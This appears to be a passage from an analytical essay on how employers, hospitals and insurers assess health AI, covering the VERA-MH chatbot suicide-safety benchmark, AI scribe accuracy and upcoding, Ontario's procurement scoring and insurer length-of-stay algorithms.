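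An employee in crisis would want someone to respond quickly. Under PHTI's depression template, the vendor reports no-show rates, sessions per person and average changes in symptoms. The template doesn't include the number of people who got worse, or how long it took a clinician to reach someone who reported suicidal thoughts. A test such as VERA-MH can score a chatbot's replies to simulated users, but the employer would still need to know what happened to its own staff.

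An employee halfway through treatment would also want to finish it. Nearly three-quarters of buyers in the 2025 survey had contracts of two years or less, and the template lets the buyer end a contract early if too few people meet the engagement threshold. The product may be working well for the few who do meet it. PHTI advises buyers to plan for people who reach a cap on paid sessions, but the template has no similar provision for people who lose their therapist when the contract ends.

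Checking a vendor's performance can also reduce users' privacy from their employer. PHTI's template lets the vendor send the buyer either identified or de-identified data. The files can include the date each person signed up, their months of engagement, and their first and last symptom scores. PHTI says employers may prefer de-identified data or an outside data warehouse, but it also reports that employers are demanding detailed, user-level data to check vendors' performance.

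Removing names may not be enough to hide employees' identities at a small company. Suppose four people at a 60-person firm use the app, and the file shows that one of them signed up on 3 March with severe depression. A manager who remembers that an employee asked for leave that week can make a good guess at who it is. US health privacy law generally stops an employer's health plan from passing on medical information for decisions about hiring, firing or promotion, but it may not cover an app that the employer offers outside the plan. Whether or not the law applies, a manager who has seen the file may still remember what it showed.

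An independent auditor could see the individual scores and give the employer only the totals, leaving out figures for very small groups. The employer could still check whether it owed the vendor money. This would also protect the quality of the data, because an employee who suspects that the boss might see the answers has a strong reason to avoid the app or to tick "not at all" beside the question about self-harm. If that suspicion grows during the year, the reported scores will improve even if employees' health does not.

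## VERA-MH, a chatbot safety test built by a company that sells to employers

An employer can use simulated users to test how a chatbot responds to suicidal people, without seeing any employee's answers. A vendor built one such test, VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health).

The vendor is Spring Health, which sells therapy, coaching and AI tools to employers and health plans. Hawrilenko writes in *We Need AI Chatbots to Identify Suicide Risk Every Single Time* that its platform covers more than 50 million people. The company co-led the development of VERA-MH with a council of outside advisers and released the code in October 2025. When Spring Health proposed the project, its chief executive, April Koh, gave as a reason that the lack of a benchmark had held back AI development on the company's own platform. Spring Health also takes the test itself and recommends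 it to the buyers who will judge the result.

### How the test works

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes the current design. A language model plays the user, following one of 100 personas. Clinicians gave 30 personas a high risk of suicide, 30 a medium risk, 30 a low risk and 10 none. The personas also differ in traits such as age, money worries, isolation and how openly they talk about suicidal thoughts. Each persona has two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot.

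Testing whole conversations makes sense because people may mention suicidal thoughts only in passing, after many messages. A reply that is harmless once can also become harmful if the chatbot keeps repeating it. The simulated users may leave when they expect to learn nothing more, and many appear frustrated when they do.

A second language model, the judge, then answers up to 35 questions about each conversation, most of them yes-or-no. The questions cover five dimensions of safety. Within each dimension, they start with the most serious failing, and the first "yes" sets the rating, so good behaviour elsewhere in the conversation can't make up for the worst behaviour.

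In an invented example, a woman tells a chatbot that she hasn't slept since she lost a promotion and that her family would be better off without her. The chatbot says this sounds exhausting and asks whether she is thinking about suicide. She says she sometimes thinks about it but is safe tonight. The chatbot responds kindly, suggests that she call her sister and look for a therapist, and wishes her good night. It never mentions a crisis line or reminds her that it is an AI.

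| Dimension | What the chatbot did | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Detects potential risk | Noticed the remark about her family | Best practice |
| Confirms risk | Asked a direct question about suicide | Best practice |
| Guides to human care | Suggested her sister and a therapist, but no crisis line | High potential for harm |
| Supportive conversation | Listened without judging her | Best practice |
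| Follows AI boundaries | Never reminded her that it is an AI | Suboptimal but low potential for harm |

A fourth rating, "not relevant", covers conversations in which there was no risk to respond to.

The results form a grid of 20 numbers showing the share of each of the four ratings on each of the five dimensions. Spring Health reports its own result as a score out of 100, but it doesn't explain in the paper or in the announcement of that score how to turn the grid into a single number. A specialist may be able to work it out from the public code, but few benefits managers could.

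The score depends heavily on the formula. Suppose best practice earns 100 points, a suboptimal rating 50 and high potential for harm 0. The conversation above then scores 70, but it would score 0 under a formula that gives 0 to any conversation with a single dangerous failing.

Even with an agreed formula, a single score can hide the difference between a clumsy chatbot and a dangerous one. Under the 100/50/0 formula, a chatbot with 64% best practice and 36% suboptimal ratings scores 82, the same as one with 82% best practice and 18% high potential for harm. An employer that saw the grid would readily choose the first. VERA-MH's developers wrote in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) that "it would be unwise to reduce safety to a single score".

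### What the clinicians' agreement establishes

The AI judge is useful only if it rates conversations much as a competent clinician would. Bentley, Belli and colleagues checked this in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), using an earlier version of the test with ten personas. They simulated 90 conversations, 30 each with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Six Spring Health clinicians with 8 to 21 years of experience rated the conversations using the same questions as the judge. Each conversation had three raters, who did not know which chatbot had taken part.

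The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreements ÷ disagreements expected by chance)

Three clinicians each gave five ratings to each of 90 conversations. Comparing the clinicians two at a time gives 1,350 pairs of ratings, and they disagreed in 229 of them. If they had assigned the same mix of ratings at random, they would have disagreed in about 975. Alpha is therefore 1 − 229/975, or 0.77, above the usual minimum of 0.70. The judge, GPT-4o, reached 0.81 when the researchers compared it with the clinicians' majority rating. Three other judge models scored between 0.77 and 0.82.

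In the team's first attempt, described in the concept paper, the judge was too lenient and matched individual clinicians' ratings only 41% to 60% of the time, depending on the dimension. The team then broke the broad ratings into narrow questions, which are easier to agree on but can miss things. For example, two clinicians can easily agree on whether a chatbot mentioned a crisis line and still disagree about whether its reply was comforting.

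The agreement shows that trained Spring Health staff and an AI judge can apply the same scoring guide consistently, but not that the guide is right. If Spring Health trains its clinicians always to offer a crisis line, all six will mark down the chatbot in the example, even if the woman would have benefited more from calling her sister. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians' shared employer may have inflated the agreement. They also don't know whether a good score means better outcomes for real users, because every conversation in the study was artificial.

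A high alpha also doesn't rule out serious misses. The four judge models caught only 77% to 85% of the cases in which most of the clinicians saw a high potential for harm. Such a judge can still help a developer find weaknesses, but it offers little reassurance about any one chatbot. In 63 of the clinicians' own 229 disagreements, one chose "best practice" and another "high potential for harm", which are opposite ends of the scale. The worst-behaviour rule makes such splits more likely, because a different answer to one question can change the rating completely.

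On a five-point scale, the clinicians gave the simulated users an average of 3.4 for how realistically they presented as people with mental health concerns and 2.9 for how they communicated, and often complained that they repeated themselves. The clinicians' view of how openly a simulated user talked about suicidal thoughts matched the researchers' instructions only 36.5% of the time. In the other cases, the simulated user seemed either more or less open than instructed. This weakens the test where it matters most, because people often hide such thoughts and hidden risk is the hardest for chatbots to recognise. The team has since given the simulated users a memory of what they have already said. That change and the additional personas should help, but the 0.81 was measured with the old version.

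The test found real problems. GPT-4o, as judge, found that in half of the 90 conversations the chatbot had failed to establish whether the user was suicidal or unsafe, and that in two it had shared information about possible suicide methods. Those chatbots are now old, but developers can fix failures this specific.

### From 76 to 82

Spring Health tested an AI tool that helps its members organise their thoughts before a first therapy session. Mathew reports in *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI* that the tool first scored 76. The results suggested that it could do more for people in the seconds between detecting a risk and handing them over to a human clinician. The company added more supportive, evidence-based guidance for those seconds, and the score rose to 82. This is a good use of a safety test, and members in crisis probably get better messages as a result.

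The size of the improvement is less clear. If the score were the percentage of 200 independent conversations that went well, the margin of error on the change would be about 8 percentage points, more than the 6 points gained. The real margin may be smaller, because each conversation gets five ratings and both rounds can use the same personas, but Spring Health doesn't report it.

Reusing the personas is also a problem because a company that has studied how its tool fails with 100 known personas will naturally fix those failures first. The personas are public, and Belli and colleagues warn that developers could tune a chatbot to them, though using new conversations each time makes this harder. Testing with personas the vendor had never seen would show how much of the gain carries over to other people.

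VERA-MH also leaves out the handover to a clinician, because it scores only the chatbot's text and ignores pop-ups and any human help outside the conversation. Two chatbots that send the same caring message would get the same score, even if a clinician calls one employee within a minute and the other after forty minutes. Spring Health says its tool can escalate to a licensed clinician at any hour, so VERA-MH may understate the safety of the company's whole service. But a buyer can't learn from the score how long employees wait.

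Mathew tells employers and health plans that the tool outperformed general-purpose chatbots, and that this shows why they should connect people with AI designed by clinicians. The comparison is slightly uneven because the tool has one narrow job, while a general chatbot has to answer almost anything. It still helps an employer choose what to offer, because employees in distress will bring up suicide whatever the software was designed for.

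### Warnings from the researchers and advice to employers

Bentley and colleagues write that VERA-MH should not "be misused as a comprehensive certification". In *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* (2026), Spring Health encourages employers, benefits consultants and policymakers to require the standard when they decide whether to adopt AI. These positions are compatible, since a buyer can require a test without treating it as proof of overall safety. But in the same release Millard Brown, the company's chief medical officer and a co-author of the study, says people deserve confidence that an AI tool "has been rigorously tested and proven safe", and VERA-MH can't prove that a tool is safe.

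The test has also become part of the company's marketing. In April 2026 Spring Health (2026) launched Guide, an AI product that supports members between therapy sessions, and announced that it scores every AI capability in Guide against VERA-MH before deployment, but it didn't name a minimum score. *The power of AI-native mental health care*, a Spring Health page for employers, also reports "0 major safety concerns" in a 2025 study without giving the number of participants. A common rule of thumb is that if nothing goes wrong among n people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. With 300 participants, zero major concerns would still be compatible with a serious problem for one user in a hundred.

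The validation study's ten authors all work for Spring Health and own equity in it, so they gain financially if the test succeeds. Yet there is little sign that they rigged it. Spring Health's first score was an unflattering 76, and the test gives no credit for the company's 24-hour clinicians. The researchers reported the missed harms and the unrealistic users. They also published the conversations and the clinicians' ratings, so anyone who distrusts the six clinicians can have others rate the same conversations.

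Open code is less useful for checking a closed product's score. An outsider can test ChatGPT, but needs Spring Health's permission to test Spring Health's tool. Belli and colleagues concede that, without an independent check of the code version and settings, a company could pick its best result. For example, a vendor could run the test five times and publish only the highest score. Belli and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that testing one chatbot costs around $220 in computing. At that price, an employer could reasonably require that an outside evaluator test the version its employees will use and hand over the full grid.

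The advisers are a partial safeguard. Spring Health (2025) lists 11 founding members of the council. Six are academics from universities including Stanford, Yale and Harvard, and five come from Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Kaiser Permanente, UnitedHealthcare and Evernorth, which buy or provide mental healthcare. Spring Health names Microsoft among its customers. The list includes no representative of patients or employees.

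Spring Health (2025) invited public feedback on the concept paper for 60 days, and the researchers say people with experience of mental illness or suicidal thoughts contributed. That gave them some influence, though less than a seat on the council would have. When Spring Health proposed VERA-MH, it also promised an independent governing body with transparent nominations and strict conflict-of-interest policies, but it did not mention the nominations or the policies when it announced the council.

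Spring Health's conflict of interest probably matters more for what the test covers than for how it scores chatbots. The company sells human therapy, so it benefits from a test that rewards chatbots for sending people to human therapists. Most clinicians would also want chatbots to do this when someone is at risk of suicide, so the company's interest matches good practice there. The two may differ if Spring Health extends the test to milder problems, where some employees would do well without a therapist.

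### What an employee might also want tested

VERA-MH deliberately tests only safety, so a chatbot could score highly and still leave its users as depressed as before. Spring Health says people who used Guide improved faster, with up to 25% greater improvement among those who most needed care. The company doesn't say in its announcement whether the study assigned people to Guide at random, so part of the gain could be a selection effect.

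Dependence takes time to develop, but VERA-MH assesses each conversation separately. It marks a chatbot down for encouraging someone to rely on AI instead of human help, but it can't detect that a user has gradually stopped calling friends, or that months of agreeable answers have made a bad decision seem wise. This is a serious gap for Guide, because its main attraction is its memory. At the launch, Mathew said that no human could hold "a decade of context" about a person and that Guide could do so safely, but VERA-MH can't support the claim about safety because it starts each conversation with no history.

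Privacy isn't one of the five dimensions either. An employee would want to know who can read the conversation and whether the employer learns about alerts, even if only as a monthly total.

The same employee may worry about being mistaken for suicidal after an ordinary complaint. VERA-MH treats a false alarm as suboptimal, with a low potential for harm. That judgment is fair if the chatbot only asks one unnecessary question, but less so if the alarm leads to an unexpected call from a clinician or a visit from the police.

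False alarms are also much more common in real life than in the test. Suppose employees have 10,000 conversations with a chatbot, and 20 of them involve a risk of suicide. If the chatbot detects 19 of the 20 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it raises about 200 false alarms and 19 real ones. Only 20 of VERA-MH's 200 conversations involve personas with no suicide risk, so a chatbot with the same error rate would probably raise no false alarms in the test. Bentley and colleagues plan to use data with more realistic rates of suicide risk, which would help to show how often false alarms occur.

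### Other tests, and the use of VERA-MH by buyers

Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports on two tests from the company mpathic that cover some of what VERA-MH leaves out. For one, 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide. The other covers eating disorders, including signs that users present as dieting, discipline or fitness. The six models tested generally handled explicit suicide risk better than vaguer cases. VERA-MH has trouble controlling how much its simulated users reveal, and this result makes that problem more important.

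Transluce's evaluation covers psychosis and mania as well as suicidal thoughts, and assesses 14 kinds of behaviour. Transluce also compared consumer apps with the programming interfaces (APIs) that most evaluators test. VERA-MH tests through an API, so its result may not hold for the app an employee uses, which can have different instructions and safeguards.

Academic researchers have studied a broader range of harms, including some that can occur without anybody mentioning suicide. According to GMJ News' *AI Chatbots Show Persistent Safety Risks in Mental Health Support, Study Finds* (2026), a study in *Nature Medicine* evaluated 810 chatbot conversations and found that the systems frequently amplified users' psychological vulnerabilities.

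OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test that more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop. It includes everyday problems such as stress and difficult relationships, because most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies. Many employees will use a chatbot for these everyday problems. But OpenAI, like Spring Health, built a test that can make the product it sells look good. None of these tests comes from an organisation of patients or users.

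It is hard to tell how many buyers rely on VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health). DHInsights, a digital health publication, suggested in October 2025 that insurers and employers might come to demand it from vendors. Spring Health has since advertised a webinar, featuring two of its executives and a Harvard member of the council, on what employers should ask about AI in their next tender. The OECD lists VERA-MH in its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, which makes the test easier to find but is not an endorsement. By early December 2026, no employer had publicly confirmed that it required VERA-MH, though employers rarely publish their tenders.

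No US federal law required it either. The House of Representatives has passed a package of online safety rules for children that covers chatbots. In *Advancing Safer AI Standards for Children and Mental Health*, Wood, a lawyer at Spring Health, asks the Senate to strengthen the disclosure rules so that people can see whether a company has tested its AI against a clinical safety standard. Wood offers VERA-MH as one model, but makes clear that it covers only adults and that young people need a test of their own. Spring Health markets its benefit for employees and their families, but an employer can't learn from a VERA-MH score how the chatbot treats an employee's teenage child.

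## Hospitals buying AI note-taking software

AI note-taking software, usually called an AI scribe, writes about a patient for other people to read, unlike a workplace chatbot, whose output the employee using it can read. The hospital or clinic buys the scribe and the doctor uses it, but the patient is the protected person, since a wrong drug in the notes could affect their treatment for years.

### From the conversation to the signed note

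The scribe records the consultation with the patient's consent. A large language model turns the recording into a draft note in the patient's electronic record, which the clinician should read, correct and sign. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account from the Cleveland Clinic, attributes the rapid uptake largely to clinicians who want relief from paperwork.

Ordinary dictation software types what the doctor says, but an AI scribe also has to interpret the conversation. Haimovich and Fazel (2026) warn in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* that these scribes can omit details, attribute them to the wrong person or make them up.

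Suppose a woman sees her doctor about knee pain and mentions on her way out that she has felt too low to cook. The AI scribe's draft note saves the doctor five minutes of typing. It also describes her diabetes in enough detail to support a higher billing code, so the hospital earns more. But it leaves out the remark about cooking, so the next doctor who opens her record won't know to ask about it. The hospital's figures on time and income would reflect both gains but not the omission.

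LSE's *Health systems are pouring billions into AI* (2026) summarises a white paper which finds that, across healthcare AI, the best-demonstrated results are time saved, billing codes captured and appointments added, while effects on patients' health remain largely unmeasured. According to the paper, this is because the people who make the purchasing decisions don't bear the consequences of getting them wrong.

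### What the randomised trials measured

Three randomised trials fit this description fairly well. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a UCLA trial that compared two scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot and Nabla, with usual note-taking. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin trial of a scribe from Abridge. In the Duke trial reported in *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), clinicians tried two unnamed products in turn.

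| | UCLA | Wisconsin | Duke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 238 physicians | 66 practitioners | 160 clinicians |
| Design | Two months, with a control group | 24 weeks, with staggered access | Two periods, no group without a scribe |
| Time on notes | 9.5% less with Nabla, no significant change with DAX | 0.36 hours a day less | Product B saved 3.2 minutes a day more than product A |
| Burnout | Some measures improved with both | Lower | Lower with both |
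| Note errors | Physicians' impressions | AI ratings of notes | Not a stated measure |
| Patients' experience | Separate survey analysis | Interviews with 20 patients | Not a stated measure |

The UCLA physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of visits, so the 9.5% is an average that includes many visits without one. If Nabla had no effect on those other visits, the saving in the visits where physicians used it was roughly 9.5% ÷ 0.295, or 32%. The researchers in the Illinois wellness trial made the same correction. Physicians probably chose the visits where they expected the scribe to help most, so using it in every visit would save less than 32%.

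In a Wisconsin trial, practitioners received the scribe in week 1, 7 or 13, assigned at random, and researchers compared them with those still waiting. The share with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Professional fulfilment, the other main measure, did not improve enough to meet the trial's threshold for significance. Work outside working hours also fell, but the drop was no longer significant once the researchers excluded the top 3% of observations.

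As in the German app trials, participants knew when they had the product and rated themselves, so the fall in burnout may be overstated. The Duke trial can show which product clinicians liked better, but not how much of the fall would have happened anyway. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reported a fall in burnout from 51.9% to 38.8% within 30 days, but it was a before-and-after study, so it can't show how much would have happened anyway either.

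Haimovich and Fazel describe a larger observational study of 8,581 clinicians at five institutions, in which those who adopted scribes spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. One of that study's researchers says in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that such modest savings probably don't fully explain the changes in burnout. A more plausible explanation is that the work becomes less tiring. Wisconsin clinicians described less mental strain and more focus on the patient, and nearly all of the ten interviewed said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if the hospital removed the software.

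### Errors that doctors catch and errors that they sign

Physicians in the UCLA trial used a five-point scale to rate how often they noticed clinically significant inaccuracies. The averages were 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, or "occasionally". The trial also recorded one mild adverse event.

An error does the patient little harm if the doctor corrects it before signing the note. The dangerous errors are the ones the doctor misses, and doctors can't report those in a survey. Suppose an AI scribe makes 50 serious errors in 1,000 notes. A careful doctor catches and reports 45, leaving 5 in the records. A hurried doctor catches and reports 20, leaving 30. The hurried doctor's survey answers make the scribe look more accurate, although six times as many errors remain in the records.

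Time spent on notes has a similar flaw as a measure of quality. It falls both when the scribe writes a better draft and when the doctor stops checking the draft. A hospital that judges its scribe by minutes saved may therefore reward less checking, which puts patients at risk.

The Wisconsin team also had an AI judge rate 7,966 notes. Accuracy averaged 4.44 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.93. Those figures are possible only if some notes scored below 3. Afshar and Baumann give no separate accuracy score for notes that clinicians wrote themselves, so the result doesn't show whether the scribe made the records better or worse.

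*Ambient scribe in general practice*, a before-and-after study, found that notes became longer and recorded more physical signs and treatment plans, but fewer symptoms. This could be harmless tidying, or it could mean the notes left out some of what patients told their doctors. The doctor had to review every summary.

A good result can also go out of date. Afshar and Baumann point out that the vendor controls the software and can change it without telling the hospital, so the scribe in week 15 may not work like the one in week 2. Their team checks usage and documentation figures every two weeks for sudden shifts. This is sensible, but if the scribe started confusing two drug names, those figures might not change.

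### Accuracy in Ontario's scoring scheme

Hospitals seldom publish how they choose AI note-taking software, but the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the Canadian province's procurement agency, Supply Ontario, scored vendors' bids. The agency set up a list of approved vendors from which doctors and other health professionals can buy.

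Vendors could earn up to 530 points and needed at least 371. The accuracy of the medical notes was worth 20 points, about 4% of the total, while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159, or 30%. No criterion had a minimum score at this stage, so a vendor could score zero on accuracy, security and control of bias and still reach 407.

Two hypothetical vendors each get 257 points on the remaining criteria, the average for approved vendors. Vendor A is a local firm whose notes are useless. Vendor B writes perfect notes but has only a small office in Ontario.

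| | Maximum | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 159 | 60 |
| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Everything else | 351 | 257 | 257 |
| Total | 530 | 416 | 337 |
| Result | | Approved | Rejected |

Vendor B would need 34 more points for local presence in order to pass, and no improvement in its notes could make up the difference. A provincial government can legitimately favour local firms, but doing so doesn't protect patients from software that records the wrong drug.

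The agency's test showed that this was a real risk. Each vendor received the same two recordings of simulated consultations and sent back the notes its system produced. Of the 20 approved vendors' systems, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 9 made things up, such as a finding of "no masses". Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes. The vendors produced the notes on their own premises, so they could have run a recording several times and sent the best version, although they had to attest that they had not edited the notes.

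Supply Ontario rejected the auditor's advice to give more weight to accuracy, security and bias. It argued that its mandatory requirements also covered them. They did, but vendors met those requirements by declaring that they complied. The agency did agree to set minimum scores in future AI tenders. This would probably help patients more than a higher weight, because a vendor could no longer make up for inaccurate notes with points from other criteria. If the minimum for accuracy were 70%, the same as the overall pass mark, a vendor would need 14 of the 20 points, while the approved vendors averaged 12.

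The remaining safeguard was the doctor's review. Doctors had official guidance to check every note, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had done so. Supply Ontario now plans to explore making confirmation mandatory. This would remind some doctors to read the draft, but others would soon confirm without thinking.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have relied on a vendor's accuracy figures before. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. Wong and colleagues tested the model on about 27,700 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2021 and found an AUC of 0.63.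 At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

Much of the gap probably arose because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes and on when clinicians began to act, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its successful predictions could include patients whose doctors already suspected an infection. In 2022 Epic released a revised version with a different definition of sepsis and less reliance on antibiotic orders, and it advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

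In a 2026 commentary for the National Academy of Medicine, Estiri asks whether a hospital can "independently validate vendor claims" on its own patients. A hospital could do this fairly easily for a scribe. It could ask patients for permission to keep a random sample of recordings, and have a pharmacist compare the drugs and doses in each with those in the signed note. The hospital could then count the errors that remained after the doctor's review, a number that none of the three trials reported.

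### Fuller notes or inflated bills

US hospitals have a financial reason to want detailed notes, because a more complex diagnosis often brings a higher payment. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.2 million visits to 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco. It measures billing in relative value units, which Medicare uses to price physicians' work. Physicians who adopted an AI scribe billed 1.81 more units a week than the others, worth about $3,044 a year at Medicare rates. Insurers did not reject their claims more often.

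Higher billing codes explain only part of the increase. Physicians who adopted a scribe billed 0.04 more units per visit and had 0.8 more visits a week. For a physician with 15 visits a week worth 1.5 units each (invented figures), the extra visits would add 1.2 units a week and the higher billing per visit would add 0.6. Physicians chose whether to use a scribe, and Holmgren and colleagues could not tell whether the increase came from more services, more accurate coding or upcoding, which means billing for a more serious condition than the patient has.

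Insurers suspect upcoding. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analysed hospital claims for the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers. They estimate that inpatient costs per member rose about 9% from 2023 to 2024, and that more intensive coding accounted for about a fifth of the rise. HFMA (2026), an association of healthcare finance managers, reports that the insurers estimate $2.3 billion in extra inpatient and outpatient spending over three years.

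Their most detailed example is anaemia after childbirth. At hospitals where the diagnosis grew fastest, its share of maternity admissions rose from 4.0% to 12.3% in three years, while transfusions rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. The transfusion rate, which Wennberg and colleagues call flat, grew by half, but the diagnosis rate tripled. Picking the fastest-growing hospitals exaggerates the trend, and these hospitals started below the others, at 4.0% against 7.9%, so some may have been recording cases they used to miss. But catching up would not explain why they ended above the other hospitals, at 12.3% against 8.2%. One insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system with especially fast growth and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis.

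That is good evidence of overcoding at some hospitals, but much weaker evidence that AI caused it. Wennberg and colleagues rely on timing and on public announcements by hospitals and vendors, and they cite research that found similar increases before these tools existed. They also discuss both scribes, which write the note, and separate coding tools, which search the whole record for diagnoses to bill. The coding tools seem the more likely cause if the problem is an extra diagnosis on a hospital bill.

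Hospitals reply that their patients are sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites an ageing population and the move of simpler cases to outpatient clinics, and notes that the case-mix index, a standard measure of how ill patients are, rose about 5% between 2019 and 2024. But the index is calculated from hospitals' billing categories, so more intensive coding would raise it too. The association also accuses insurers of inconsistency, because some describe their members as sicker when it raises their own income and then use automated rules to pay hospitals less for complex cases. Insurers may well be treating hospitals unfairly, but that doesn't show that the hospitals' codes are right.

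The Wisconsin trial offers better support for the hospitals. Professional coders scored 6,110 notes on how well each supported the diagnoses on the final bill. Notes written with the scribe averaged 6.87 out of 10, and the others 5.94. The scribe seems to produce better-documented bills, though a well-documented diagnosis can still be wrong if the note is wrong. According to Axios, insurers and providers in a working group convened by PHTI agreed that coding intensity had risen, but they have yet to settle how much of the increase was justified.

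Errors in medical records can affect patients beyond the cost of their insurance. A woman whose record wrongly lists anaemia after her first delivery may face extra tests or worry during her second pregnancy.

### What the vendor gets paid for

Vendors have adapted their sales pitches to what hospital finance departments want. *Policy brief*, an article on AI scribes and what it calls the "coding arms race", describes how the pitches have moved from relieving burnout towards raising revenue. It cites competition as one cause. At least one basic scribe is available free, so companies need something else to sell, and help with billing is an obvious choice.

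How the vendor is paid can strengthen this incentive. In *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*, Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024) distinguish usage-based prices, such as a licence for each scribe user, from performance-based prices, such as a share of the revenue that a coding tool brings in. A vendor paid per licence has a reason to promote use, while one paid a share of revenue has a reason to find more diagnoses, including doubtful ones.

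Suppose a vendor receives 20% of any extra billing. If billing rises by $3,044 a year per physician, the vendor earns about $609 a year from each one. If its engineers halve the number of wrong drug names, it earns nothing extra. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that the engineers will work on billing. A flat licence fee removes that bias from the contract, but the vendor still has to persuade the hospital to renew. The hospital can see its income much more easily than its undetected errors.

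An AI scribe can pay for itself without raising bills. In Wisconsin, the number of clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, which cut costs by $4.4 million. A hospital with savings like these is free to judge the software by the quality of its notes.

### Whether relief for clinicians reaches patients

Hospitals can argue that a less exhausted doctor listens better, makes fewer mistakes and stays in the job longer. This is plausible, and patients would benefit even if nobody had designed the software with them in mind. But the trials provide much stronger evidence that the software relieves clinicians than that this relief has those effects.

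In the Wisconsin interviews, patients described clinicians as more attentive, with clearer explanations and more readable notes. But the researchers invited 856 patients and interviewed 20, and people who volunteer to discuss their doctor's new software may be unusually keen on it. In the general practice study, the scribe cut documentation by 43 seconds per consultation without shortening the consultation, so doctors may have had slightly more time for the patient. Patients' ratings of their experience did not change, and neither patients nor doctors thought communication had improved.

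UCLA Health's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* (2026) registers a larger test using the randomised groups from the UCLA trial. The test draws on surveys in which patients rated whether their physician explained things clearly, listened carefully, showed respect and spent enough time with them. The registry entry listed no results when UCLA last edited it in January 2026.

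AI scribes may also make it easier for patients to get appointments. In the five-institution study, clinicians with scribes each saw about 0.49 more patients a week. But a hospital that fills the saved time with appointments can't also count it as rest for the doctor or extra attention for each patient. Haimovich and Fazel advise against adding appointments before checking the effect on workload and safety.

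Even a good result on the UCLA survey would not show that the notes are accurate, because a doctor can have an excellent conversation with a patient and then sign a note with the wrong dose. Patients could help find such errors, since most know which drugs they take and why they came in. A hospital that already surveys patients after each visit could attach the note and ask whether anything in it is wrong or missing.

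## Insurers using algorithms to limit care

An insurer saves money when a patient gets less care, whether or not the patient needed that care, whereas a hospital saves nothing when its AI scribe records the wrong drug.

Insurers have a strong incentive to limit care in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. The government pays them a fixed amount for each member, so they keep more money whenever they refuse to cover a treatment. Care after a hospital stay is an obvious place to save. In 2022, traditional Medicare paid about $14,650 for an average stay in a skilled nursing facility, where people recover from a stroke or a fall, and about $1,907 for 30 days of care visits at home. Medicare Advantage insurers negotiate their own rates, but they can probably save a similar amount by sending a patient home instead of to a facility.

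### nH Predict and the length of a stay

nH Predict is software that estimates how long a patient will need care in such a facility, based on the records of similar patients. Its developer, naviHealth, has belonged since 2020 to UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare, so the vendor and one of its main buyers have the same parent company.

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019. The tool projected 16.6 days of care. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth refused further coverage on day 17.

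An estimate like this can help a family prepare for a discharge, but it makes a poor limit on care. Suppose half of a group of similar patients need 10 days and the other half need 24. The group's average is 17 days, but no patient in it needs exactly that long. If the insurer stops paying on day 17, half of the patients lose a week of care they needed. The recorded stays will then average 13.5 days, and a tool trained on those records would give the next patients a shorter estimate.

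The estimate becomes a target when managers judge staff by how closely they follow it. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs* cites an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that UnitedHealth managers wanted clinical staff to keep stays within 1% of the projected days. For a projection of 16.6 days, 1% is four hours. If the goal applied to the average across an employee's patients, the employee could give one person an extra week only by sending others home early. Either way, a patient who leaves on time meets the goal even if they can't yet climb the stairs at home.

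UnitedHealth says it uses the tool only as "a guide". That may be its written policy, but employees may not use the tool that way if their performance reviews depend on keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length it predicts.

### What the Senate investigators found

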